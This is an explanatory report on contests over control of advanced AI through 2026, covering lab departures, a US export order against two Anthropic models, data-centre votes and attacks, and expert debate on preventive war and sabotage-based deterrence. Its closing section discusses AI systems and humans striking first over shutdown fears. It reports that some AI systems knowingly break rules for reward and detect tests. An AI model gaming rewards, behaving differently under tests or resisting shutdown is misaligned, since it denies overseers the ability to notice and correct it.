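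### Did leaving settle anything?

Each departure settled who would run a particular company, but not how fast to build advanced AI or how much risk to accept, because the people who left kept building it.

Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 but kept it private, partly to avoid speeding up the competition. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. TechCrunch reported that in the spring of 2023 Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI over safety, was raising money by arguing that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. By 2026, Claude was competing with the products of OpenAI and Google, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

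The failed attempt to remove Altman also led to new companies. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. Mira Murati, who had been interim chief executive during the crisis, left that September and later founded Thinking Machines Lab.

The race began before the splits. OpenAI's founders started it partly to keep Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, from controlling advanced AI alone. If Amodei's group had stayed, they would have been improving OpenAI's models, and OpenAI might have pulled further ahead. Having a rival may also have improved safety practices. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within a year. Nobody can say whether the world would be safer if the founders had stayed together, but their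 separation left more companies trying to be first.

Musk and OpenAI have kept fighting in court. xAI accused OpenAI of inducing an xAI engineer to steal trade secrets, but a San Francisco judge found that xAI had failed to show this, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out* (Chen, 2026) reports that she dismissed the suit with prejudice, so xAI can't file the same claims again. Musk also sued Apple and OpenAI. In September 2026 he moved to drop Apple from that suit after a settlement, and the judge in that case refused to let OpenAI see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026).

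Like the Dassler brothers, the founders of these companies became peaceful competitors. But the rivalry between Adidas and Puma put nobody else at risk. If advanced AI is as dangerous as several of these founders have said, their peaceful separation may still increase the danger to everyone else.

### A government and a company

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Late that night the company turned both off for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order applied to foreigners inside the United States too, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic probably had no quick way to tell which of its users were American.

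The government cited national security but did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Two weeks after the order, the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026). On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the end of an 18-day standoff. Anthropic announced the same day that it would begin restoring access on 1 July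 (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

It is unclear whether Anthropic or the government gained more from the deal. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic got its products back, and the government had shown that one department could take a company's best models off the market overnight.

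Anthropic could have ignored the order, but breaking American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. It could have sued, but a lawsuit might have taken longer than a negotiation. Moving its staff and computers abroad would have been difficult, and taking controlled technology out of the country would itself have needed a licence. Because these alternatives were poor, Anthropic complied, so the case counts as uncontested dominance, even though the two sides then negotiated the terms for restoring access.

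According to an analysis in Lawfare, the government now has a licensing system in practice. OpenAI initially limited the release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a public order. If officials had asked privately and OpenAI had blamed the delay on testing, outsiders might never have counted the episode as a contest.

AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

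Of the cases in this record, the accord comes closest to shared control. The companies accept some common rules but keep their models, unlike the owners of American fissile material after 1946, who did not keep theirs. The commitments are voluntary, but the companies signed them less than four months after seeing the Commerce Department act against Anthropic, and a company that refused could reasonably have expected more difficulty with its next release. It is too early to say whether the accord restrains anyone, since its first deadline has not yet passed.

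### Data centres at the ballot box

Many people who oppose AI can vote on whether a company may put a data centre in their town, though most can't resign from a laboratory or sue its founders. On 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures that would restrict data centres. They sided against the industry nearly everywhere, and its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents of the data centres complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

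In August 2025 a poll by the news site Heatmap found registered voters evenly split on having a data centre built near them. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, notes that by May 2026 support had fallen to 21 per cent and opposition had risen to 71 per cent. Some commentators suspected China of stirring up the backlash, which would have made a local quarrel part of a contest between states. Masley found mainly ineffective bot farms, hostile coverage in Chinese state media, and a billionaire who funds fringe American groups, none of which could plausibly explain so large a change.

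New York adopted the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centres, according to The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026). The state said it aimed to hold down electricity bills and protect the environment.

These votes decide where companies may build but have little direct effect on who controls AI. A developer that loses in one town can try another, much as a beaten village in Carneiro's Amazon could clear a new patch of forest. The contest would become more serious if enough states followed New York, because developers would begin to run out of places to build. The measures also gave voters no way to stop a more capable model. Blocking a data centre can protect the local water supply, but if the centre is built in the next state instead, the vote does little for people who think AI will kill everyone.

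### Shots, a firebomb and vandalism

Shortly before one in the morning on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 times at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis. He and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside, and neither was hurt. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. Gibson had publicly supported the project, which many residents opposed. The police called the shooting a targeted attack, and the FBI joined the investigation, but there was no record of an arrest by late October, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026).

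Four days after the shooting, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Less than an hour later, police allege, the same man tried to smash the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security guards that he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas.

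According to *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), officers found a Texas man with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document titled "Your Last Warning". Prosecutors say that in the document he called for killing AI executives and investors, listed names and addresses, asked others to join him, and admitted to trying to kill Sam Altman.

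Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a category that includes Molotov cocktails under American law. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Moreno-Gama also faces state charges, including two counts of attempted murder. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*. He has also pleaded not guilty to the federal charges.

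In June the police were looking for a young woman who they thought might have helped the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's San Francisco home. She had telephoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). At a hearing on 8 July his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence was not pursuing it then. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

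In September vandals struck at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal.

The most direct assessment of this violence is *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), which the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published on 22 October. According to Exame's summary, the study classes both April attacks as terrorism, which it defines as violence by people outside government who intend to kill and to advance a political aim by intimidating a wider audience. It finds that opposition to AI could become a new terrorist cause but has not yet done so. Neither attack killed anyone, and CSIS found no link between the attackers, no organisation directing them, and no chain of individuals inspiring one another.

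The study also lists signs that would change this conclusion, including coordination between attackers, copying of earlier methods, and open support for violence from extremist groups. CSIS would be particularly concerned if more opponents came to believe that protests and elections can't stop the technology. It cites the African National Congress, which formed an armed wing in 1961 after police shot protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the party. As a counterexample, it cites the movement against nuclear energy and weapons, which stayed mostly peaceful during the Cold War.

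By that standard, the ballot results in November were reassuring. Unlike the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in 1830, opponents of data centres can vote, and they have been winning. The results are less reassuring about people with Moreno-Gama's alleged motive, because local votes don't address the fear that AI will cause human extinction. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage's study *Beyond Misuse* (2026) reports that investigators found online writings in which Moreno-Gama warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end that way.

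Other researchers see more of a pattern. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, agrees that anti-technology attacks in several countries are mostly the work of lone individuals and small cells, but finds some coordination and a growing tendency to choose the same kinds of target, such as critical infrastructure and prominent people in technology. Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, writes that the trend is accelerating. One of her examples is a plot to attack a public fight outside the White House with explosive drones. The plot is thin evidence of an anti-AI attack, because its connection to AI is that one suspect had been in contact with a group whose complaints included data centres using up local water.

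The counts depend heavily on such judgements. CSIS reports that people had destroyed more than 240 Flock Safety cameras in the United States by early September. These cameras use AI to read number plates, but people who break them may object to police surveillance and have no opinion about advanced AI. White supremacists in Michigan and Texas have put antisemitic messages on banners and stickers opposing data centres, which suggests that some extremists are using a popular cause for their own purposes.

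The April attacks resemble the early sabotage and assassinations in de Garis's scenario. His next stage requires a movement that accepts killing. A May briefing from The Soufan Center (2026) reports that many organisations critical of AI distanced themselves from the firebombing and from violent protest. Such distancing is a mild form of the restraint that groups impose on their own members in Fearon and Laitin's model. The Soufan Center's monitoring also found that explicit and credible threats were only a small part of the online opposition to data centres.

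The authorities could weaken that restraint by treating all opponents as suspects. Abrams notes that law enforcement agencies have begun monitoring local opposition to data centres as a possible threat to national security. She and CSIS both argue that the authorities should watch for signs of violent intent and leave peaceful opponents alone. In *A Silent Escalation*, Lubrano (2026) similarly warns against treating legitimate worries as a security problem.

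### Drones over the Gulf

The most destructive attacks on AI infrastructure so far came from a state. In March 2026, after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes interrupted services for banks and other businesses in the region, and the damage was still unrepaired in September.

Iran may have struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf to weaken the American military, which uses commercial computing. Iran's Fars news agency said the strike in Bahrain was connected with support for that military. Iran may also have wanted to make the war expensive for the Gulf states and American companies. There is little sign that it was contesting control of AI. The centres mostly rented out ordinary computing and storage, and destroying them would hardly have slowed the development of advanced models,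 which takes place mostly in the United States. Iran was also firing at many other targets in the Gulf at the time.

The strikes were therefore part of a wider war, as most attacks on nuclear facilities have been. But they show how exposed data centres are. A data centre is large, easy to find and full of expensive equipment, and a cheap drone can put it out of service for months. Iran had less reason to hold back than most countries would, because sanctions already kept it from buying Amazon's services and its own companies did not rely on the computers it was damaging. China or a European country would have to consider the harm to its own companies.

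No government is known to have used force against another mainly to stop it from developing advanced AI. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022, and China has responded with its own trade restrictions, but the two countries have not fought over it.

### Twelve contests by outcome

The table sorts these contests by their outcome as of early December 2026. It counts the 41 ballot measures as one contest and omits the Flock cameras and the White House plot because they are only weakly connected to control of AI.

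| Outcome | Contest | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | Shots at Ron Gibson's home, April 2026 | No injuries, and no recorded arrest by late October |
| Violence | Firebomb at Sam Altman's home, April 2026 | No deaths, suspect pleaded not guilty |
| Violence | Vandalism at Mila, September 2026 | Mila was one of several targets of anti-AI anger that year |
| Violence | Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres, March 2026 | Damage unrepaired in September |
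| Separation | Amodei's group leaves OpenAI and founds Anthropic, 2021 | The two companies became competitors |
| Separation | Sutskever and Murati leave OpenAI, 2024 | Each founded another AI company |
| Shared control | White House accord, September 2026 | First deadline at the end of December |
| One side prevails without fighting | OpenAI's board tries to remove Altman, November 2023 | Altman returned within five days |
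| One side prevails without fighting | Musk sues OpenAI, 2024–26 | OpenAI won because Musk sued too late, and he said he would appeal |
| One side prevails without fighting | US government restricts two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Anthropic withdrew them and restored access from 1 July |
| One side prevails without fighting | Local votes on data centres, November 2026 | The industry lost nearly all of them |
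| One side prevails without fighting | New York's moratorium on the largest data centres, 2026 | Developers can still build in other states |

Four of the twelve contests involved violence, but that proportion means very little. Counting each ballot measure separately would lower the violent share from a third to about 8 per cent, and counting each broken Flock camera as well would raise it to more than 80 per cent. The contests are also not independent, since the same few companies and founders appear in most of them. The count leaves out concessions that companies made in private.

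None of the violence gave the attackers any control over AI. Altman still runs OpenAI, and Iran gained no say in how American companies develop their models. Control changed hands only through resignations, negotiations, official orders or votes.

That may be because nearly all the parties were subject to courts and police. Musk could sue OpenAI instead of using force, and Anthropic knew that the government could enforce its order. Only Iran and the United States had no higher authority over them, and the violence between them had begun for other reasons. These cases are therefore a better guide to quarrels within one country than to a contest between the United States and China.

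The stakes were also lower than they could become. No one in the table stood to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to impose their will on every rival and keep doing so. Anthropic lost the use of two models for 18 days, and three of the directors who had voted to remove Altman lost their seats on the board. Musk lost a lawsuit but still owned a competing AI company. All of them could give way because they would have another chance, but a government whose rival was about to gain such a lead might not expect one.

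## Expert assessments of war between states over advanced AI

States have not yet fought a war over advanced AI, so experts assess the risk using bargaining theory and analogies with earlier weapons, especially nuclear ones. Some conclude that a race between the United States and China makes an attack more likely, while others conclude that war is unlikely. Few estimate the probability of war, and such estimates cannot be checked against past cases.

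### Why a race might invite an attack

The pessimistic argument starts from the claim that the first state to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this claim in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines robot factories multiplying until the leading economies grow by tens of per cent a year. Within a decade at most, those economies would far outproduce all others and could field millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He admits that unknown obstacles might slow this down, but thinks the advantage would be decisive even without godlike inventions.

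If that is right, the rivals face a severe commitment problem. The shift in power would be large, might take only months, and might be permanent. A country close to superintelligence could promise to leave its rivals alone and share the wealth, and its rivals would much prefer that to a nuclear war. But states keep such promises partly because other countries can punish them if they don't, for example by cutting off trade. Nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage. A rival that wants to stay independent therefore has a reason to attack before the breakthrough.

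Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use this reasoning against people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would be decisive, and thinks other governments understand this too, should expect those governments to consider an attack. They don't themselves claim that it would be decisive.

In their view, the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing to build it and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably reveal such a large project. Or China might be confident enough of winning to keep racing instead of attacking. The race would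 then have to be very close, and the United States would have no lead that would give it time to make its systems safe.

Racing to build advanced AI gains the United States little if China can steal the results, and China has more reason to attack if it can't steal them. Moving the work to one heavily guarded site would keep out spies but make the work easier to stop with a single strike.

Katzke and Futerman think an attacker would hope to keep the war small. It might use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few small nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, expecting that the United States would not risk its cities by escalating. They also cite the organisers of *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about AI development. The organisers saw players who were behind in the race regularly enter direct military conflict, although these players did not risk losing real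 cities.

A preventive strike makes sense only if leaders take the threat seriously, trust the strike to work and expect to contain the war that follows. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose Chinese leaders see a 20 per cent chance that an American project will leave China defenceless, and believe a strike would halve it. If they consider nuclear war as bad as being defenceless, the strike makes sense only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 10 percentage points. If they put the original danger at only 4 per cent, or expect a strike to reduce the 20 per cent by just a tenth, the limit falls to 2 points.

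Speed could make these judgements worse. The essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) reach different conclusions about the danger. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, is the most worried contributor. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The United States and the Soviet Union had years to work out how to live with nuclear weapons, and set up their hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis. AI can change the strategic position within weeks or months. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike immediately, even with incomplete information.

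Brundage also describes a "flash war", in which automated weapons and warning systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. The name comes from the stock market's flash crash of 2010. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another of the essays, agrees with Blainey that wars don't start by accident. The historical evidence supports him, but it comes from wars in which people made the decisions, so it may be a poor guide to wars between automated systems.

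Brundage concludes that continuing as before will likely lead to an international crisis or something worse. Most international crises end without war, so this conclusion does not imply that war is likely.

### Would the lead be decisive?

James Fearon, whose bargaining model the pessimists rely on, doubts that advanced AI would shift power between nuclear states enough to cause a war. In his essay for the same collection, he argues that a country can't safely invade or dictate to a rival that can destroy some of its cities. To remove that threat, AI would have to let the country either destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used or stop every one from reaching its target.

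To disarm a well-prepared rival, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The defender could add decoys. It could also choose among its plans by tossing coins, and no AI system would have the information needed to predict the results. A cyberattack on the defender's communications would probably work only temporarily, and the defender could disconnect its most important systems from outside networks.

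Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. A country could smuggle one in the way criminals smuggle drugs, or send it to a port in an underwater drone. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how little a large economic lead can achieve against nuclear weapons. The country has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its bombs make it very dangerous to invade. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can therefore outbid the side with the bigger army.

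If Fearon is right, a nuclear state can survive coming second in AI and has little reason to start a preventive war. Countries without nuclear weapons would have less protection. Fearon guesses that AI would help defenders more than attackers in conventional war, because better targeting is most dangerous to troops crossing open ground.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think humans may be unable to predict whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. People who try may be like gorillas trying to imagine how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty on either side, including certainty that superintelligence would be decisive.

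A bigger weakness in Fearon's argument is that defenders need time to build submarines, disperse launchers and lay decoys. If AI improved a rival's first-strike ability within a few months, a nuclear state might be vulnerable before it could respond. It might also respond dangerously, for example by programming missiles that nobody could redirect after launch. Fearon accepts that such measures carry risks, and that fear of a first strike could push both sides towards war in a crisis, but he thinks a planned surprise attack is much less likely.

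Other writers doubt that any lead would be large or clear enough to exploit. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time, and think a state that did get ahead would not know how long its lead would last. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win easily on the battlefield, because armies adapt quickly when they are losing. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that systems that perform well in controlled tests often fail when an enemy is trying to defeat them.

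Mueller points out that a government might attack because it wrongly expects a rival's lead in AI to be decisive. He therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what its AI could do in war. The US government would find this hard even if it tried, because AI companies influence expectations more than it does and attract investment by raising them.

It is unclear what American and Chinese leaders believe about advanced AI. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", yet his administration has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the winner to dominate the world would be unlikely to do that. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing towards superintelligence. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, notes that influential people in China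 are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Chinese leaders who share that doubt have little reason to bomb American data centres, but they could change their minds quickly if the models kept improving.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the danger of attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

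Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would hold back from bidding for AI dominance because they would expect rivals to sabotage the project. Those rivals might start by spying on it and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its power supply or data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers already deter each other in this way. To keep the deterrence stable, they suggest that governments make clear how they would escalate and that companies build data centres away from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

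The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak in one important way. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if attacked, and the threat succeeds if it never has to act on it, but MAIM requires a government to attack a rival that hasn't attacked anyone, and to attack again if the rival rebuilds.

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr replied for RAND that the threat isn't credible. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later essay by one of the three, restates their objections. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, or count on good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify starting a war. They also see no obvious point at which an attack should begin. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney wrote their own critique, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't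 Work*.

Brundage suggests that states could partly solve the problem of where to draw the line by agreeing on safety standards and threatening force against a government that clearly broke them. But they would have to reach that agreement first, and it would not make the targets any easier to destroy.

Sabotage limited enough to avoid starting a war may achieve little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. It didn't cause a war, but Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium. Mueller sees the same trade-off in attacks on AI. Small or subtle attacks are easier to deny, and therefore harder to deter, but they will probably achieve less.

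Retaliation in kind might not deter a state that is losing the race. It could be glad to lose its own data centres if the leader lost better ones. Mueller concludes that the leader would have to threaten something worse than damage to its rival's AI industry, but the rival may doubt that the leader would risk a wider war over a few data centres.

He also finds that the ways of preventing an attack can work against each other. A country can protect its data centres so that a strike would fail, or leave them exposed to reassure a rival that an attack could still stop the project, but it can't do both fully. The United States would find it hard to leave its data centres exposed because several private companies own them and have strong reasons to protect them.

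In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour making the US AI industry more resilient and developing defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons, regardless of who reaches AGI first. This could also make the United States less likely to attack, since a country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to bomb the leader. However, a rival may think these preparations are meant to protect an American bid for dominance.

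An attacker would do best to strike before the system was built, because afterward its owner could copy it to other sites. But at that stage the attacker would have the least evidence that the project would succeed.

### Could a rival see the breakthrough coming?

IAPS expects China to follow American progress closely, because Chinese spies are skilled and American AI projects probably can't keep them out. Katzke and Futerman agree that a large project would be hard to hide. The RAND critics of MAIM can accept this, because China may know that a company is training a very large model without knowing whether it will be superintelligent.

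Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the main danger is uncertainty about how far rivals have got, because governments will assume the worst if that uncertainty lasts a long time. She would therefore prefer faster progress, provided that outsiders could follow it through published tests and estimates of computing power. AGI might then help by showing leaders how others were likely to interpret their actions.

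Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which now looks too long. Rendall and colleagues report that many people expect it within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. They suggest that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, may be in its early stages because AI agents already do much of the engineering.

Clearer information would avert wars that start from misjudgement, but it might not avert a preventive war. In Powell's model, the declining side attacks without misjudging its rival. Better information would calm fears if it showed that a rival was a long way from superintelligence, but if the rival turned out to be six months away, it could give a cautious government the evidence it had been waiting for before attacking.

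Uncertainty about AI capabilities can make leaders bolder or more careful. Rendall and colleagues worry that two governments could each overestimate their chances, since nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. One side might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already disabled its weapons. Fearon thinks the fear of hidden hacking could make war slightly less likely, because neither side could trust its own equipment in a complicated operation. His reasoning applies when both sides have doubts. If only one side has broken into the other's systems, that side has less reason to hesitate.

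### How likely is an attack?

The most systematic assessment is RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), which sets out the conditions that increase or reduce the pressure for a preventive attack and applies them to three scenarios. Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

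According to the newsletter *Import AI*, the RAND researchers consider an attack most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. These are largely the beliefs that Aschenbrenner wanted American leaders to adopt. *Import AI* notes that explaining to governments how powerful AI may become could help them prepare for it, but could also give them a reason to attack.

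The RAND researchers also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Katzke and Futerman worry mainly about the opposite case, in which a state that is behind attacks the leader. A state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to attack a strong rival on the basis of a forecast, whereas a state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might be able to use it in the attack. Schub's study of nuclear programmes also found that the danger was greatest when one side was dominant.

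The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s counts against the RAND finding. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly, partly because it had too few bombs and poor intelligence. A state with the first AGI might have better weapons and intelligence. But if its rival already had nuclear weapons, it would risk nuclear retaliation, which Truman did not face.

The phrase "low in absolute terms" gives no figure, and even a low probability can be alarming when the possible result is nuclear war. A chance of 1 per cent a year, for example, would add up to nearly 10 per cent over a decade.

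China might also have better options than attacking. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let American companies do the expensive early work, steal or copy the results, and try to put them to use faster. Bombing American laboratories would then destroy research that China hoped to exploit. This strategy makes sense only if the American lead would not be decisive.

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, also give reasons to doubt that states would go to war. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might fail to stop a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China attacking another nuclear power over work that looks harmless.

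However, they think this could change if a rival's AI systems were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A government might then accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid being dominated, as the United States did during the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison supports only part of their claim, because President Kennedy took a serious risk to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba but chose a naval blockade over bombing them and then made a deal.

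Despite their differences, Rendall and colleagues and the RAND researchers both consider war unlikely while leaders doubt that a decisive advantage is coming, and more likely if leaders become convinced that it is. A low estimate of the risk made now could therefore quickly become outdated. A sudden run of new weapons or scientific discoveries from one country might convince the other's leaders, who would then have little time to decide what to do.

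### Taiwan and smaller wars

A war involving AI could also start over another issue, most obviously Taiwan, with its chip factories. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. American export controls could add to the danger, because the less China can buy from Taiwan's best factories, the less it would lose if a war destroyed them. The United States would still lose its main source of advanced chips.

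China claimed Taiwan long before anyone made chips there, and its leaders have other reasons to want the island. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force it to give in. Such an attack would be part of a wider war, as most past strikes on nuclear facilities were. Fearon suggests that better AI targeting could help China disable nearby American forces at the start of an invasion, though he thinks the United States could reduce this danger by hiding and dispersing its missiles. In Fearon's scenario, AI would affect whether China expected to win, but the war would not be over control of AI.

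Wars between smaller countries could also draw in the great powers. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that researchers have neglected this danger. One of their models multiplies the number of smaller wars by the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that begin to escalate, and the share of escalations that nobody manages to stop.

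They don't give figures for the model, but an example shows that the success rate of diplomacy matters most. In 2024 there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Suppose that a tenth of them drew in opposing great powers, that 2 per cent of those escalated, and that diplomats stopped 95 per cent of the escalations. The model would then give about a 0.6 per cent chance of a great-power war. If diplomats stopped only 90 per cent, the chance would double.

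Kempkey and colleagues think AI could weaken this last safeguard because automated weapons leave leaders less time to respond and convincing fake recordings make it harder to know what has happened. No proxy war during the Cold War turned into a direct war between the superpowers, which they attribute to constant and sometimes barely successful crisis management, not to a low underlying risk. They now worry about India and Pakistan because, for the first time, each is backed by a different great power.

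Smaller wars also let armies test AI weapons, and rivals may speed up their own programmes after seeing the results. Fighters can take what they learn elsewhere. Mexican drug cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020 and 260 in the first half of 2023, and some people linked to cartels have reportedly gone to Ukraine for drone training. But the attacks increased before those reports, and the skills that spread were people's own skills.

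Kempkey and colleagues aim to test whether smaller wars might be at least a tenth as important as great-power wars as a source of catastrophe. They can't answer this because they don't estimate the risk of great-power war, and they judge only the direction of each effect, not its size. But they give good reasons not to assume that a war between the United States and China would have to start with an attack on AI.

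### AI systems as a party

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the bargaining model to people and AI systems that have roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with ours. People would struggle to measure such a system's strength or understand its intentions, and its abilities might grow suddenly, so neither side could rely on an agreement to last. Rendall and colleagues describe the result as a security dilemma. People would fear that the AI was about to become the stronger side, and the AI would expect them to shut it down. Each could have a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

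One objection is that the model takes both sides' goals as given. A state can't rewrite its rival's goals, but developers shape an AI system's goals in training and can retrain it if they notice a problem. There would be two sides to bargain only if developers failed at this. The system would also have to be strong enough to fight but too weak to take control without fighting, and it could pass through that stage quickly if progress were fast.

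This makes a war in Goldstein's sense less likely, but the danger of losing control remains. Some AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn rewards in training, and the most advanced can often detect tests. Developers might therefore not notice the problem in time to correct it.

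## Whether control of advanced AI can be divided or shared

Rival governments could settle a contest over advanced AI peacefully by building separate systems, trusting the leader not to abuse its lead, putting the technology under common rules, or sharing the wealth it creates. Any such settlement lasts only while both sides prefer it to fighting, which is hard to arrange when one of them is rapidly growing stronger.

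### Two supply chains

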